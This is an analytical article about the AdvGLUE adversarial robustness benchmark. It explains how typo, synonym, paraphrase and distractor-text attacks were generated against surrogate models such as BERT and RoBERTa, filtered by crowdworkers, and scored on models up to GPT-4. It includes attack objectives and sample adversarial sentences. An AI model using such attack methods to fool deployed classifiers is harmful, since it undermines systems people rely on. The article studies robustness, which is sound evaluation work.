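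A substitute word taken from a database can match a sense of the original word that the sentence doesn't use. The first item in the public part of adv-SST2, which Wang and colleagues released on Hugging Face, calls a film "an uneven treat that bores fun at the democratic exercise". The original surely had "pokes fun". Poking and boring can both make holes, so the substitution seems likely to have come from a knowledge base, though a different attack may have produced it. The label is still positive, but film critics mostly use "bores" as a complaint, so the edit adds a cue for the wrong label. A typo usually only removes a cue for the right label.

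CompAttack combines these kinds of edit. It is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that will produce a wrong answer, by minimizing

L(e*) = ‖e*‖ₚ + c · g(x′)

Here e* is the change to the vectors that represent the words, and ‖e*‖ₚ is its size. x′ is the altered sentence, and g(x′) measures how far the attack is from its goal. The constant c sets how much reaching the goal matters compared with keeping the change small. Most changes to the vectors don't correspond to any real word, so the method restricts them to typos, related words from a dictionary-like database, and words that BERT represents similarly. *DecodingTrust* lists an attack called SemAttack in place of Wang and colleagues' CompAttack, and the descriptions of the two match closely.

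### Rewritten sentences

Three methods change the structure of a whole sentence. One of them, SCPN, is a paraphrasing system made of two networks. The first expands a short grammatical template into a full structure for the new sentence, and the second writes a sentence with that structure. Wang and colleagues used the ten most frequent templates from a large collection of paraphrases.

T3 encodes a sentence as a vector using its grammatical tree, shifts the vector in small steps to push the surrogate toward a wrong answer, and turns the result back into words. The edit can be very small. In one example, the premise included the words "has never really let this idea go" about Jobs, and the hypothesis was "Jobs never held onto an idea for long." T3 changed "has" to "had", and the prediction went from contradiction to entailment.

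AdvFever has 23 templates that rearrange common sentence patterns and are meant to preserve their meaning. One template rewrote the SST-2 sentence "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film." The new version begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film" and calls the film "i 'll bet the video game", because the template treated the original's opening words as a name. The label is negative, but the surrogate models predicted positive.

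In principle, these edits disturb cues that depend on word order or fixed phrases. Scrambling the words changed fewer than 20% of RoBERTa's SST-2 answers in an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, while SCPN fooled the surrogates on about 65% of the SST-2 sentences they had classified correctly. A paraphraser like SCPN also drops and replaces words, which is probably why it did much more damage than scrambling.

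### The filters

Each edit to a word or to sentence structure then had to pass three filters, the first two of them automatic.

The transfer filter took edits found against one surrogate and kept only those that also fooled the other two. Wang and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses that models share, and an edit that fools one network may only exploit an accident of its training. Both of the traced examples passed. The surrogates would therefore score zero on everything that got through. Two of the three are versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, so passing is rather weak evidence of a weakness in language models generally. ELECTRA's poor performance on the finished benchmark is better evidence, because ELECTRA wasn't a surrogate.

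The fidelity filter then removed edits that strayed too far from the original. For word-level attacks, the limit was 15% of the words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), which introduced SememePSO, reports that SST-2 sentences average 17 words. An attack can change at most two words in a sentence of that length. In a sentence of six words or fewer, even one change exceeds the limit, so the word-level part can't include sentences that short.

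The "bybble" sentence is well under the limit, with 1 changed word in 18 (5.6%). In the "mathcing" pair, the one changed word is 16.7% of the six-word premise, which is over the limit, but only 10% of the premise and hypothesis together. Wang and colleagues presumably counted the words of the whole pair, or counted "uh-huh" as more than one word.

A paraphrase can change most of a sentence's words and keep its meaning, so limiting the number of changed words makes little sense. For rewritten sentences, the researchers instead used BERTScore, which matches each word of one sentence with the most similar word of the other, using vectors that depend on context, and combines the similarities into one score. They kept the highest-scoring examples from each attack, so even if an attack produces mostly poor paraphrases, the best of them are kept.

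Neither automatic filter checks whether the original label is still right. Swapping "good" for "bad" changes only one word, and a paraphrase can drop a "not" and still closely resemble the original. Wang and colleagues therefore hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as a third filter. About 100 workers per task first labeled 20 ordinary GLUE examples and saw the right answer after each one. Those who got at least 85% right, 70 for SST-2 and 33 for MNLI, could go on to the altered examples. The training batches paid $0.40 for SST-2 and $1.00 for MNLI, and the main work paid twice as much.

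The workers labeled altered examples in batches of ten, with each batch from a single attack. Five workers labeled each example, and it stayed in only if at least four of them chose the original label. So at least four of the five workers labeled the "bybble" sentence positive, and at least four of the five said that the "mathcing" premise entails its hypothesis.

Requiring four of five workers to label an item correctly is a demanding standard. If each worker independently labels an unaltered item correctly 85% of the time, which was the pass mark in training, the chance that at least four of five get it right is 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵, or about 84%. Roughly one unaltered item in six would therefore fail too. The filter thus removes items that are hard for people as well as items whose meaning has changed. The remaining items should be fairly easy for human readers, as an adversarial test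 set requires.

### Items that skip the filters

Wang and colleagues included two kinds of examples in the benchmark without applying the transfer, fidelity or annotation filters: ordinary examples with distracting text added, and examples that people wrote or generated from templates. They consider these examples valid either by definition or because crowdworkers had already checked them.

The distracting text comes from two sources. CheckList, a method for testing particular abilities of language models, adds random web addresses and user handles. StressTest, a collection of tests for inference models, appends "and true is true", "and false is not true", or five repetitions of "and true is true" to the hypothesis. SST-2 has no hypotheses, but the *SST2* page of aiXamine, a platform that runs adv-SST2 as a test, lists both web addresses and true statements among the set's attacks.

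The claim of validity by definition holds for the true statements. A hypothesis joined to a statement that is always true remains true in exactly the same situations, so its relation to the premise can't change. The additions do change the surface cues that MNLI models use. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) helps to classify these changes by dividing the stress tests into word overlap, negation, length mismatch and spelling errors.

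"And false is not true" adds a negation, which MNLI models associate with contradiction. "And true is true" contains no negation, but it lowers the proportion of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. For example, one published pair has the premise "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn" and the hypothesis "Severn said the people were not welcome there". Four of the hypothesis's eight words (50%) appear in the premise. Appending "and true is true" to the hypothesis changes this to five of twelve (42%), since the premise also contains "and".

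Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment suggests that this matters. Two of the patterns they tested measured overlap as a proportion, and removing those patterns lowered the probability of entailment by 13.2 and 11.4 points on average. On the Severn pair, the surrogates switched from entailment to contradiction. Dilution could explain why they stopped predicting entailment, but not why they predicted contradiction rather than neutral. The "not" already in the hypothesis may have contributed to that.

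Repeating the phrase five times adds 20 words, which would make the Severn hypothesis 28 words long, compared with 10 for the premise. MNLI models associate a hypothesis much longer than its premise with the neutral label. The appended texts therefore push models toward different labels, and a model that resists one may still fail on another.

Unlike the other items, most of the hand-written ones aren't edits of existing examples. For SST-2, Wang and colleagues took CheckList cases about negation and the order of events, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." The sentence has one positive word and one negative word, so counting sentiment words can't determine its label. A model has to recognize from "used to" that the complaint no longer holds. All three surrogate models wrongly labeled the sentence negative.

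For MNLI, they took StressTest's cases about numbers. In one, the premise is that two people could clean a house in 3 hours if one of them worked twice as fast, and the hypothesis is that they could do it in less than 6 hours. The sentences are nearly identical. The surrogates answered contradiction, but the correct answer is entailment, which depends on comparing 3 with 6.

Adv-MNLI also includes pairs from ANLI, a dataset whose writers tested their examples against a language model as they wrote, trying to fool it. In one pair, the premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the hypothesis is that she lives in Italy. The right label is neutral, because the premise doesn't specify where she lives. Neither this pair nor the one about cleaning the house has an unaltered version for comparison, so a wrong answer may reflect the difficulty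 of the problem rather than the effect of an edit.

### What the two test sets contain

Before adding the unfiltered items, Wang and colleagues calculated how many examples the average filtered attack had contributed. They then drew the same number from each unfiltered source, with the same proportions of labels. These are the resulting test sets, with MNLI's matched and mismatched pairs counted together:

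| Kind of item | Method | adv-SST2 | adv-MNLI | Filtered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | TextBugger | 197 | 402 | yes |
| Synonyms | TextFooler | 204 | 69 | yes |
| Words predicted from context | BERT-ATTACK | 91 | 114 | yes |
| Substitutes from a knowledge base | SememePSO | 175 | 161 | yes |
| Combined word edits | CompAttack | 64 | 128 | yes |
| Rewritten sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 211 | 217 | yes |
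| Added distracting text | StressTest, CheckList | 320 | 386 | no |
| Negation and order of events | CheckList | 158 | 0 | no |
| Numerical reasoning | StressTest | 0 | 194 | no |
| Pairs written to fool a model | ANLI | 0 | 193 | no |
| Total | | 1,420 | 1,864 | |

Edits to single words make up 51% of adv-SST2 and 47% of adv-MNLI. Items that skipped the filters make up another 34% and 41%. The hand-written cases about negation and time appear only in adv-SST2, while the number problems and the ANLI pairs appear only in adv-MNLI. A model's scores on the two sets can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to sentiment or inference.

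The table shows large differences in how much weight each attack gets, although Wang and colleagues say their sampling makes the weights similar. Adv-MNLI has nearly six times as many typos as synonyms, whereas adv-SST2 has about equal numbers. The sampling fixed the number of unfiltered items, but the number of filtered items still depended on how many had survived. A model that handles typos well but synonyms poorly would get a misleadingly high overall score on adv-MNLI.

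The labels are also less balanced than in the source data. Adv-SST2 has 830 positive and 590 negative items, so a model that always answers "positive" would score 58.5%, compared with 50.9% on the ordinary validation set. Adv-MNLI has 706 entailment, 565 neutral and 593 contradiction pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" would score 37.9%.

### Public and hidden parts

Finally, Wang and colleagues divided the items into a public part and a hidden part. They randomly assigned 90% of the original GLUE examples and 90% of the hand-written items to the hidden part. They kept all edited versions of a GLUE example in the same part, so nobody could tune a model on a public version of a sentence and then test it on a hidden one. The totals in the table are for the hidden part.

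The hidden part of adv-SST2 contains 1,262 edited items made from about 785 source sentences (90% of 872). Many source sentences must therefore appear in several versions. A model that misclassifies one version may well misclassify the others, so the set has fewer independent test cases than items.

The public part is much smaller. On Hugging Face, it has 148 sentences in adv_sst2, 121 matched pairs in adv_mnli, and 162 mismatched pairs in adv_mnli_mismatched. To get a score on the hidden part, a team had to upload its model to CodaLab, a competition platform that ran the test and returned results for each type of attack. Many researchers used the public part instead. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023), for example, evaluated models on the 148 sentences and the 121 matched pairs because the test set wasn't public.

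According to the AdvGLUE website, the team later added a second public file, in March 2023, that gives the attack method and original text for each item. In January 2024 it released the test set with similar annotations. Anyone can now compare a model's answers before and after each edit. A score for "adv-SST2" can therefore refer to either 148 or 1,420 sentences, and papers don't always make clear which.

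AdvGLUE++ is a separate benchmark that *DecodingTrust* introduced in 2023 as an extension of AdvGLUE. The original edits had targeted BERT-like models, so *DecodingTrust* added new attacks aimed at models such as Alpaca that generate text word by word. AdvGLUE++ has its own SST-2 and MNLI parts, including mismatched pairs, and *Generalizing Trust* (2025) measures robustness by averaging accuracy over the benchmark's six tasks. The search for AdvGLUE++ items used different surrogate models, so scores on it aren't comparable with scores on adv-SST2 and adv-MNLI.

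## How models have scored on the two sets

### The first results, from 2021

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested them on the hidden parts of both sets. All six scored above 93% on the SST-2 validation sentences and above 85% on the MNLI validation pairs, but none reached 67% on either adversarial set. In the table, the first MNLI figure is for matched pairs and the second is for mismatched pairs, except that ELECTRA has only one validation figure.

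| Model | SST-2 validation | adv-SST2 | MNLI validation | adv-MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 93.23% | 33.03% | 85.78 / 85.57% | 28.72 / 27.05% |
| RoBERTa (Large) | 95.99% | 58.52% | 89.74 / 89.86% | 50.78 / 39.62% |
| T5 (Large) | 95.53% | 60.56% | 88.98 / 89.20% | 48.43 / 38.98% |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 95.18% | 66.83% | 89.29 / 89.88% | 51.83 / 44.17% |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 97.13% | 58.59% | 90.71% | 14.62 / 20.22% |
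| DeBERTa (Large) | 96.33% | 57.89% | 90.95 / 90.85% | 58.36 / 52.46% |

A model that always answered "positive" would score 58.5% on adv-SST2. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa all scored within a point of that, and BERT scored far below it. On adv-MNLI, BERT and ELECTRA did worse than random guessing. The edits must have pushed these two models toward particular wrong answers, because if they had only confused the models, the answers would have been close to random. This is partly expected, since most of the items are edits that had already fooled other models.

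The BERT in the table is a fresh copy of the surrogate BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed. The surrogate would score zero on the filtered items, but the fresh copy got between 32% and 46% of them right on average across AdvGLUE's five tasks, depending on the kind of edit. Many of the edits therefore seem to have depended on quirks of particular training runs, even though each had to cause errors in three surrogates.

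Validation accuracy was a poor predictor of adversarial accuracy. ELECTRA had the highest validation score on SST-2, but ALBERT, about two points behind, scored highest on adv-SST2. On MNLI, ELECTRA and DeBERTa were almost tied on the validation pairs, but DeBERTa scored four times as high as ELECTRA on the matched adversarial pairs.

### Which edits did the most damage

Wang and colleagues also reported each model's accuracy on each kind of item. Averaging their figures over the six models gives this order, from least to most damaging:

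| Kind of item | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Words predicted from context | 60.0% | 45.2–73.5% |
| Typos | 57.4% | 32.0–74.9% |
| Substitutes from a knowledge base | 56.3% | 45.9–70.4% |
| Synonyms | 55.6% | 42.0–66.7% |
| Combined word edits | 52.9% | 33.9–62.5% |
| Rewritten sentences | 51.8% | 43.5–63.8% |
| Negation and order of events | 41.0% | 16.3–69.0% |
| Added distracting text | 39.7% | 24.2–49.1% |
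| Numerical reasoning | 32.1% | 23.2–52.1% |
| Pairs written to fool a model (ANLI) | 20.6% | 13.5–26.9% |

The last two rows are adv-MNLI scores because only that set contains such items. The other rows are averages over several GLUE tasks, so they only approximate the scores on the two sets.

The four hardest kinds of examples are the ones that did not go through the filters. Adding "and true is true" or a random web address lowered scores more than rewriting the whole sentence, although a reader can ignore the addition. On MNLI, the added words disrupt several of the cues that Ravuru and Srivastava found. The number problems and ANLI pairs may be harder because they need arithmetic or careful reading.

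In Wang and colleagues' figures, combined edits were the most effective word edits on average, and typos were less effective than synonyms. This doesn't really support their claim that typos and knowledge-base substitutes are the most effective. But the five kinds of word edit are only seven points apart, so the order probably doesn't mean much.

### What robust training changed

By 2021, researchers had several training methods meant to make language models harder to fool. FreeLB trains the model on word vectors that have been shifted slightly to increase its loss. SMART adds a penalty when such small shifts change the model's output. InfoBERT uses a penalty from information theory to make the model discard noisy details of its input. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each method changed the scores compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

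| Method | adv-SST2 | adv-MNLI, matched | adv-MNLI, mismatched | AdvGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART on BERT | −7.8 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −3.4 |
| SMART on RoBERTa | −7.6 | −5.2 | −3.6 | +3.5 |
| FreeLB on RoBERTa | +3.2 | −19.2 | −12.0 | +0.3 |
| InfoBERT on RoBERTa | −10.9 | −0.4 | +1.6 | −4.2 |

On the sentiment and MNLI sets, scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe SMART and FreeLB as particularly helpful for RoBERTa, but this is true only for the average over all five tasks, and FreeLB's gain is tiny. SMART's gain came mainly from RTE, the small inference task, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 70.4% on 304 items.

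FreeLB's results on MNLI are the most striking. The method raised RoBERTa's ordinary validation accuracy by about one point but lowered its accuracy on the matched adversarial pairs by 19 points.

The methods may have failed because they guard against small shifts in a word's vector. Such a shift reasonably approximates swapping in a close synonym, but adding a sentence is a much larger change. SMART's results for RoBERTa fit this explanation. With SMART, RoBERTa's average accuracy across tasks rose on all five kinds of word edit, fell slightly on added text (from 41.9% to 40.1%), and stayed at 28.35% on the number problems.

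### Training on a few examples

A model trained on only a few examples has less chance to learn a dataset's quirks. Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested whether this makes the model more robust. They trained ALBERT on 64 examples per label and averaged the results over five runs.

Three of the four methods combine fine-tuning with prompting. For sentiment, they put "It was" and a blank after the review and train the model to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". Unlike ordinary prompting, this changes the model's weights. The simplest version, LM-BFF, also shows the model a similar solved example for each label. PET trains several models with differently worded prompts and combines their answers. iPET extends PET by having the models label extra sentences, which become training data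 for the next round.

| Training method | SST-2 | adv-SST2 | MNLI, matched | adv-MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95.2% | 66.8% | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 64 per label | 85.6% | 56.2% | 52.3% | 37.7% |
| LM-BFF | 94.0% | 54.1% | 76.7% | 47.1% |
| PET | 93.4% | 61.7% | 74.6% | 55.6% |
| iPET | 93.4% | 65.9% | 76.1% | 60.3% |

On SST-2, LM-BFF almost matched full fine-tuning on ordinary sentences but did 13 points worse on adversarial ones. Nookala and colleagues conclude that this kind of few-shot training is less robust, and that using extra unlabeled data or several prompts can reverse the effect.

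The comparison uses the relative drop, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the ordinary accuracy. On SST-2 the relative drop is about 30% for full fine-tuning and 42% for LM-BFF, but on matched MNLI it is about 42% for full fine-tuning and 39% for LM-BFF. The measure makes weak models look more robust, because a model that guesses on both sets has no drop. Ordinary fine-tuning on 64 examples looks robust on MNLI, with a relative drop of 28%, probably because its ordinary accuracy was already low.

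iPET's MNLI result is more interesting. It scored 13 points below full fine-tuning on ordinary pairs and 8.5 points above it on adversarial ones. This is what one would expect if full training teaches a model MNLI's cues along with the task. However, the full fine-tuning figures match those of Wang and colleagues' ALBERT on the hidden part, and it isn't clear that the few-shot models took the same test. Nookala and colleagues refer to an AdvGLUE "test set" in one place and an "evaluation set" in others. If they used the public part for the few-shot models, the comparison mixes two sets of items.

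Scores with LM-BFF also varied with the model and the number of examples. The smallest ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, scored 34.2% on adv-SST2, and the largest, with 235 million, scored 54.1%. The gap on ordinary sentences was much smaller (85.6% and 94.0%). Going from 16 to 256 examples per label raised the adv-SST2 score from 56.5% to 63.1%, though it dipped in between. These figures are rather noisy, since the same ALBERT setup scored 47.1% on adv-MNLI in one of the paper's tables and 51.6% in another.

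BERT scored 29.9% on adv-SST2 after training on 64 examples per label, and Wang and colleagues' BERT scored 33.0% after training on all 67,349 examples. A model can't learn much from 128 sentences about which rare words go with praise, so BERT's weakness on this set probably comes mostly from its pretraining or from how it splits unfamiliar words, and much less from cues in the SST-2 training data.

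### ChatGPT and GPT-4

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* tested OpenAI's chatbot within months of its release, in its version of February 13, 2023. The researchers gave it an instruction and the sentence, with no solved examples, and used the public part of each set. ChatGPT got 59 of the 148 sentiment items wrong, for an accuracy of 60.1%, and 39 of the 121 matched MNLI pairs, for 67.8%. (The paper calls its measure an attack success rate, but nearly all the figures are whole numbers of errors divided by the full number of items, so they are plain error rates.)

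ChatGPT had the best score of the ten models on both sets. On the sentiment set, it classified only one more sentence correctly than Flan-T5, a much smaller open model. The paper gives no scores for the unedited sentences, so readers can't tell how many of ChatGPT's 59 errors on that set were due to the edits.

*DecodingTrust* did include the unedited sentences. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's hidden part, again without solved examples, using three prompts. The first described the task briefly and the second in more detail. The third warned that an adversary might have added typos, grammatical errors or synonyms, and included an instruction to ignore them.

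| Model and prompt | SST-2, unedited | adv-SST2 | MNLI, unedited | adv-MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short | 87.4% | 69.9% | 83.0 / 81.2% | 70.0 / 68.0% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 86.6% | 68.0% | 78.3 / 81.9% | 67.8 / 69.9% |
| GPT-4, warning | 88.0% | 75.1% | 83.3 / 84.5% | 70.2 / 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, short | 84.2% | 62.6% | 68.1 / 72.9% | 57.7 / 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, detailed | 82.6% | 61.1% | 66.3 / 73.8% | 54.4 / 57.3% |
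| GPT-3.5, warning | 82.2% | 58.7% | 70.0 / 75.5% | 52.9 / 50.3% |

The best fine-tuned model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time scored 59.1% on adv-SST2 and 64.0 / 57.9% on adv-MNLI. GPT-4 beat it on both sets with every prompt, although the leaderboard model was well ahead on the unedited sentences, with 96.0% on SST-2. GPT-4 was not fine-tuned on these datasets, so it may have gained less accuracy from their cues and had less to lose when the sentences were edited. The comparison also favors GPT-4 because the edits were designed to fool models like BERT.

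*DecodingTrust* concludes that the choice of prompt made no significant difference, which is fair for GPT-4's average over all the tasks, apart from a dip with the detailed prompt. But on adv-SST2, the warning raised GPT-4's score by five points over the short prompt and lowered GPT-3.5's by four. Part of GPT-3.5's fall may have come from replies that weren't one of the permitted answers. With the warning, these made up 9.8% of its replies to adversarial items, averaged across tasks, compared with 2.1% for the short prompt. GPT-3.5 often replied that the sentence was jumbled or had no clear meaning, and GPT-4 sometimes called a review neutral. Both replies count as errors, though a person might say the same about some of these sentences.

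GPT-4 did well on the items with typos, getting 9.4% wrong across tasks, compared with 68% for the fresh copy of BERT. It also did well on the hand-written cases about negation and the order of events, getting 12.3% wrong, compared with 42.5% for GPT-3.5. But it still got 37.2% of the items with added true statements wrong, even though these statements are about as easy to ignore as a typo. GPT-4's progress was therefore quite uneven.

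*DecodingTrust* also tested GPT-4 on the full SST-2 validation set, where its accuracy was 94.4%, seven points higher than on the unedited versions of the adversarial items. The prompts may have differed, but the unedited items also seem to be harder than average. If so, comparing adv-SST2 with the full validation set would overstate the effect of the edits, because GPT-4 gets some of these items wrong even without them.

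### AdvGLUE++

*DecodingTrust* found the edits in AdvGLUE++ by attacking three open models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 depend heavily on which model the edits came from.

| Model attacked to find the edits | GPT-4, SST-2 | GPT-4, MNLI | GPT-3.5, SST-2 | GPT-3.5, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (original AdvGLUE) | 69.9% | 70.0 / 68.0% | 62.6% | 57.7 / 53.0% |
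| Alpaca | 77.2% | 65.7 / 61.7% | 64.9% | 53.4 / 52.0% |
| Vicuna | 84.6% | 47.4 / 31.5% | 72.9% | 22.9 / 19.7% |
| StableVicuna | 78.6% | 71.4 / 61.9% | 70.6% | 62.6 / 52.9% |

*DecodingTrust* presents AdvGLUE++ as a stronger test than AdvGLUE because GPT-4's average fell from 78.2% on AdvGLUE to between 55.6% and 63.3% on AdvGLUE++. But on sentiment, both models did better on AdvGLUE++, whichever model the edits came from. Much of the drop in the average came from other tasks, especially identifying duplicate questions, where GPT-4 fell from 92.2% to 23.1% on the Alpaca items. The sentiment part of AdvGLUE++ is probably easier for GPT-4 because AdvGLUE++ contains only word edits, without the added text and rewritten sentences on which GPT-4 did worst.

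The very low MNLI scores on the Vicuna items need to be read with caution. GPT-4's overall accuracy on these items is almost the same as its accuracy on the ones made with SemAttack, so nearly all of them must come from that method. For the other methods, several error rates are exact multiples of 1/13 or 1/17, which suggests only a handful of items each. Vicuna was also trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it may share some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses, which may affect the scores too.

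### Later versions and the newest tests

In *Robustness Over Time* (*IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*), Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama (1 to 3) and Qwen (1.5 to 3). They used AdvGLUE sentences but did not specify whether these came from the public or the hidden part. They also tried adversarial wording in the instruction and in the solved examples, with either zero or three solved examples per prompt. They found no consistent improvement from one version to the next. For instance, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o did worse than its predecessors when both the solved examples and the test sentence were adversarial.

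Some of the differences seem to have little to do with the edits. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 18.9% on ordinary SST-2 sentences, compared with 87.4% for the previous version (June) and 74.2% for the next (January). Liu and colleagues checked the replies and found that the November version often ignored the required answer format, so its low score doesn't mean that it misread four fifths of the reviews. They also report that the Qwen models were less accurate on adversarial sentences than on ordinary ones in only 29 of 50 cases.

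The setup may also lower newer models' scores. Liu and colleagues allowed a single token of output and raised the probability of the label words, which makes the answers easy to score but prevents the models from reasoning step by step. Their results are better evidence of how models perform when limited to one-word answers than of what the newer models can do.

Researchers tested two of the models every week from late January 2024. On February 16, OpenAI switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. In the same week, when prompts included no solved examples, accuracy fell on ordinary SST-2 and MNLI items and, to varying degrees, on adversarial ones. A score reported for "GPT-3.5" without a version or date could therefore come from either version.

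Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training is part of the problem. To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became better at refusing harmful requests and worse at SST-2 and two other GLUE tasks. They tested only one small model and one training set, so the experiment shows that this trade-off can happen but doesn't explain the results for GPT or Llama.

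The aiXamine platform has tested the most models. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) used 38,054 items from AdvGLUE++ and 576 from AdvGLUE, which is the size of AdvGLUE's public part counting only matched MNLI pairs. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled particularly with the MNLI items. The platform's robustness score is the mean of the scores on the two sets, so one AdvGLUE item counts as much as 66 AdvGLUE++ items.

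*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform had covered more than 120 models by August 2026. GPT-5 ranked first overall, but that ranking combines nine areas, including privacy and code security, and doesn't measure sentiment or inference separately. The paper's most dramatic robustness result concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Two models with the same architecture but different training scored 56.9 and 2.6. Random guessing would score close to 50% on most of these tasks and 33% on MNLI, so the model with 2.6% was probably giving hardly any valid labels. Deniz and colleagues interpret the result as a collapse of robustness, but a test on ordinary sentences would show whether the adversarial edits had anything to do with it.

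None of these results covers the leading models of December 2026, which all came out after the August study. GPT-4's scores from 2023 don't show how those models would do.

### Why the scores don't form one ranking

Published adv-SST2 scores for GPT-3.5 models include 60.1%, 62.6% and 86.3%. The first two are the ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 results given above. The third is from *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which asked models to state their confidence in each answer. Its percentages fit a test of 131 sentences. These are probably the 148 public sentences minus the hand-written ones, which have no unedited version.

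In that study, GPT-3.5 got every unedited sentence right, while in *DecodingTrust* it scored 84.2% on the unedited counterparts of the hidden items. This difference on unedited sentences accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 62.6% and 86.3%. It could be due to the prompt, the model version, easier sentences or training data that included SST-2, which has been public since 2013.

The public and hidden parts also differ in their mix of labels. Always answering "positive" scores 58.5% on the hidden part of adv-SST2 and 51.4% on the public part, so a model that scores 58% is just below this baseline on the hidden part but 6.6 points above it on the public part. The public part also has a wide margin of error because it contains only 148 sentences.

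Training makes an even larger difference. DeBERTa (Large) scored 57.9% on the hidden part after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on SST-2. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* lists DeBERTa (Large) at 33.1% on the public part, apparently for a copy trained on natural language inference but not on SST-2's film reviews. If so, the scores belong to two different models with the same name, and putting them in one table would be misleading.

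Scores on newly attacked variants are also hard to interpret, because each attack searches for changes that fool a particular model. Within AdvGLUE++, GPT-4's matched MNLI score ranges from 47.4% to 71.4%, depending on which model the researchers attacked. A low score can mean that the attack was strong or that the tested model resembles the attacked one.

Even with the same items and model, papers measure different things. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of language models compressed to take up less memory, used the SST-2 and MNLI parts of AdvGLUE++ and measured the drop in accuracy:

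Δ = (1/N) Σ (1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ])

Here xᵢ is an original sentence, xᵢ′ its edited version, yᵢ the correct label and N the number of sentences. Each bracket is 1 if the model f answers correctly and 0 if not. In the confidence study, the open model Llama-3-8B scored 61.8% on the original sentences and 42.0% on the edited ones, so Δ is 19.8 percentage points. The relative drop that Nookala and colleagues use would be 32%, and the error rate on the edited sentences is 58%. The attack success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 94%, because it depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong, which can't be calculated from these totals.

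A smaller drop can also result from a model doing worse on the original sentences. When the researchers had Llama-3-8B reason step by step before answering, its drop shrank from 19.8 points to 2.3 because its accuracy on the originals fell to 44.3%. Its accuracy on the edited sentences stayed at 42.0%.

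## How far the labels and scores can be trusted

A wrong answer on an edited sentence counts against a model only if the original label still fits. For the filtered items in adv-SST2 and adv-MNLI, the main evidence on whether it does is the crowdworkers' votes on each item.

### How many edits failed the filters

For each of their eight automatic attacks, Wang and colleagues report the share of successful edits that the filters removed. The average is 85.8% for SST-2 and 93.4% for MNLI. (AdvFever pulls the SST-2 average down with a rate of 60%, but it produced almost no successful edits in the first place. The other seven attacks average 89.5%.)

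In their abstract, they write that around 90% of the adversarial examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators too. Their own breakdown for the five word-level attacks doesn't support this, because most of the rejected edits never reached an annotator:

| Fate of a successful word-level edit | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't fool the other surrogates | 61.5% | 41.4% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% | 39.4% |
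| Fewer than four of five workers agreed | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 5.6% |

The annotators saw only about a fifth of the edits. They rejected 53% of the SST-2 edits they saw, or 12% of all SST-2 edits, and 71% of the MNLI edits they saw, or 14% of all MNLI edits.

The second pair of figures probably exaggerates how often an attack makes the original label wrong. When an edit reverses the sentiment, every model that reads the new sentence correctly is counted as fooled, so the edit easily passes the transfer filter. The annotators therefore saw an unusually high share of sentences with wrong labels.

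Typos passed the annotators' check much more often than the other word edits. On MNLI, 65% of the typos that reached the annotators passed, compared with 22% of the synonyms. This is the main reason adv-MNLI has nearly six times as many typos as synonyms.

### How well the annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the annotators' actual agreement with what chance would produce:

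κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. For example, if five workers split four to one on an item, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so that item's share is 0.6. Pₑ is the share expected if the annotators had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| | SST-2 | MNLI |
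|---|---|---|
| Kappa before filtering | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Kappa after filtering | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Kappa on 100 ordinary items | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Human accuracy after filtering | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With two equally common labels, Pₑ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.26 means that 63% of pairs agreed, and a kappa of 0.52 means that 76% did. By a common convention, values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial.

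Part of the rise after filtering is automatic, because the filter keeps an item only if at least four of five workers agree, so P can't fall below 0.6. The lowest possible kappa is therefore about 0.2 for SST-2 and 0.4 for MNLI. AdvFever's few surviving SST-2 items have a kappa of exactly 0.20. The observed kappa of 0.52 for SST-2 means the workers were unanimous on roughly 40% of the filtered items, with one dissenter on each of the rest.

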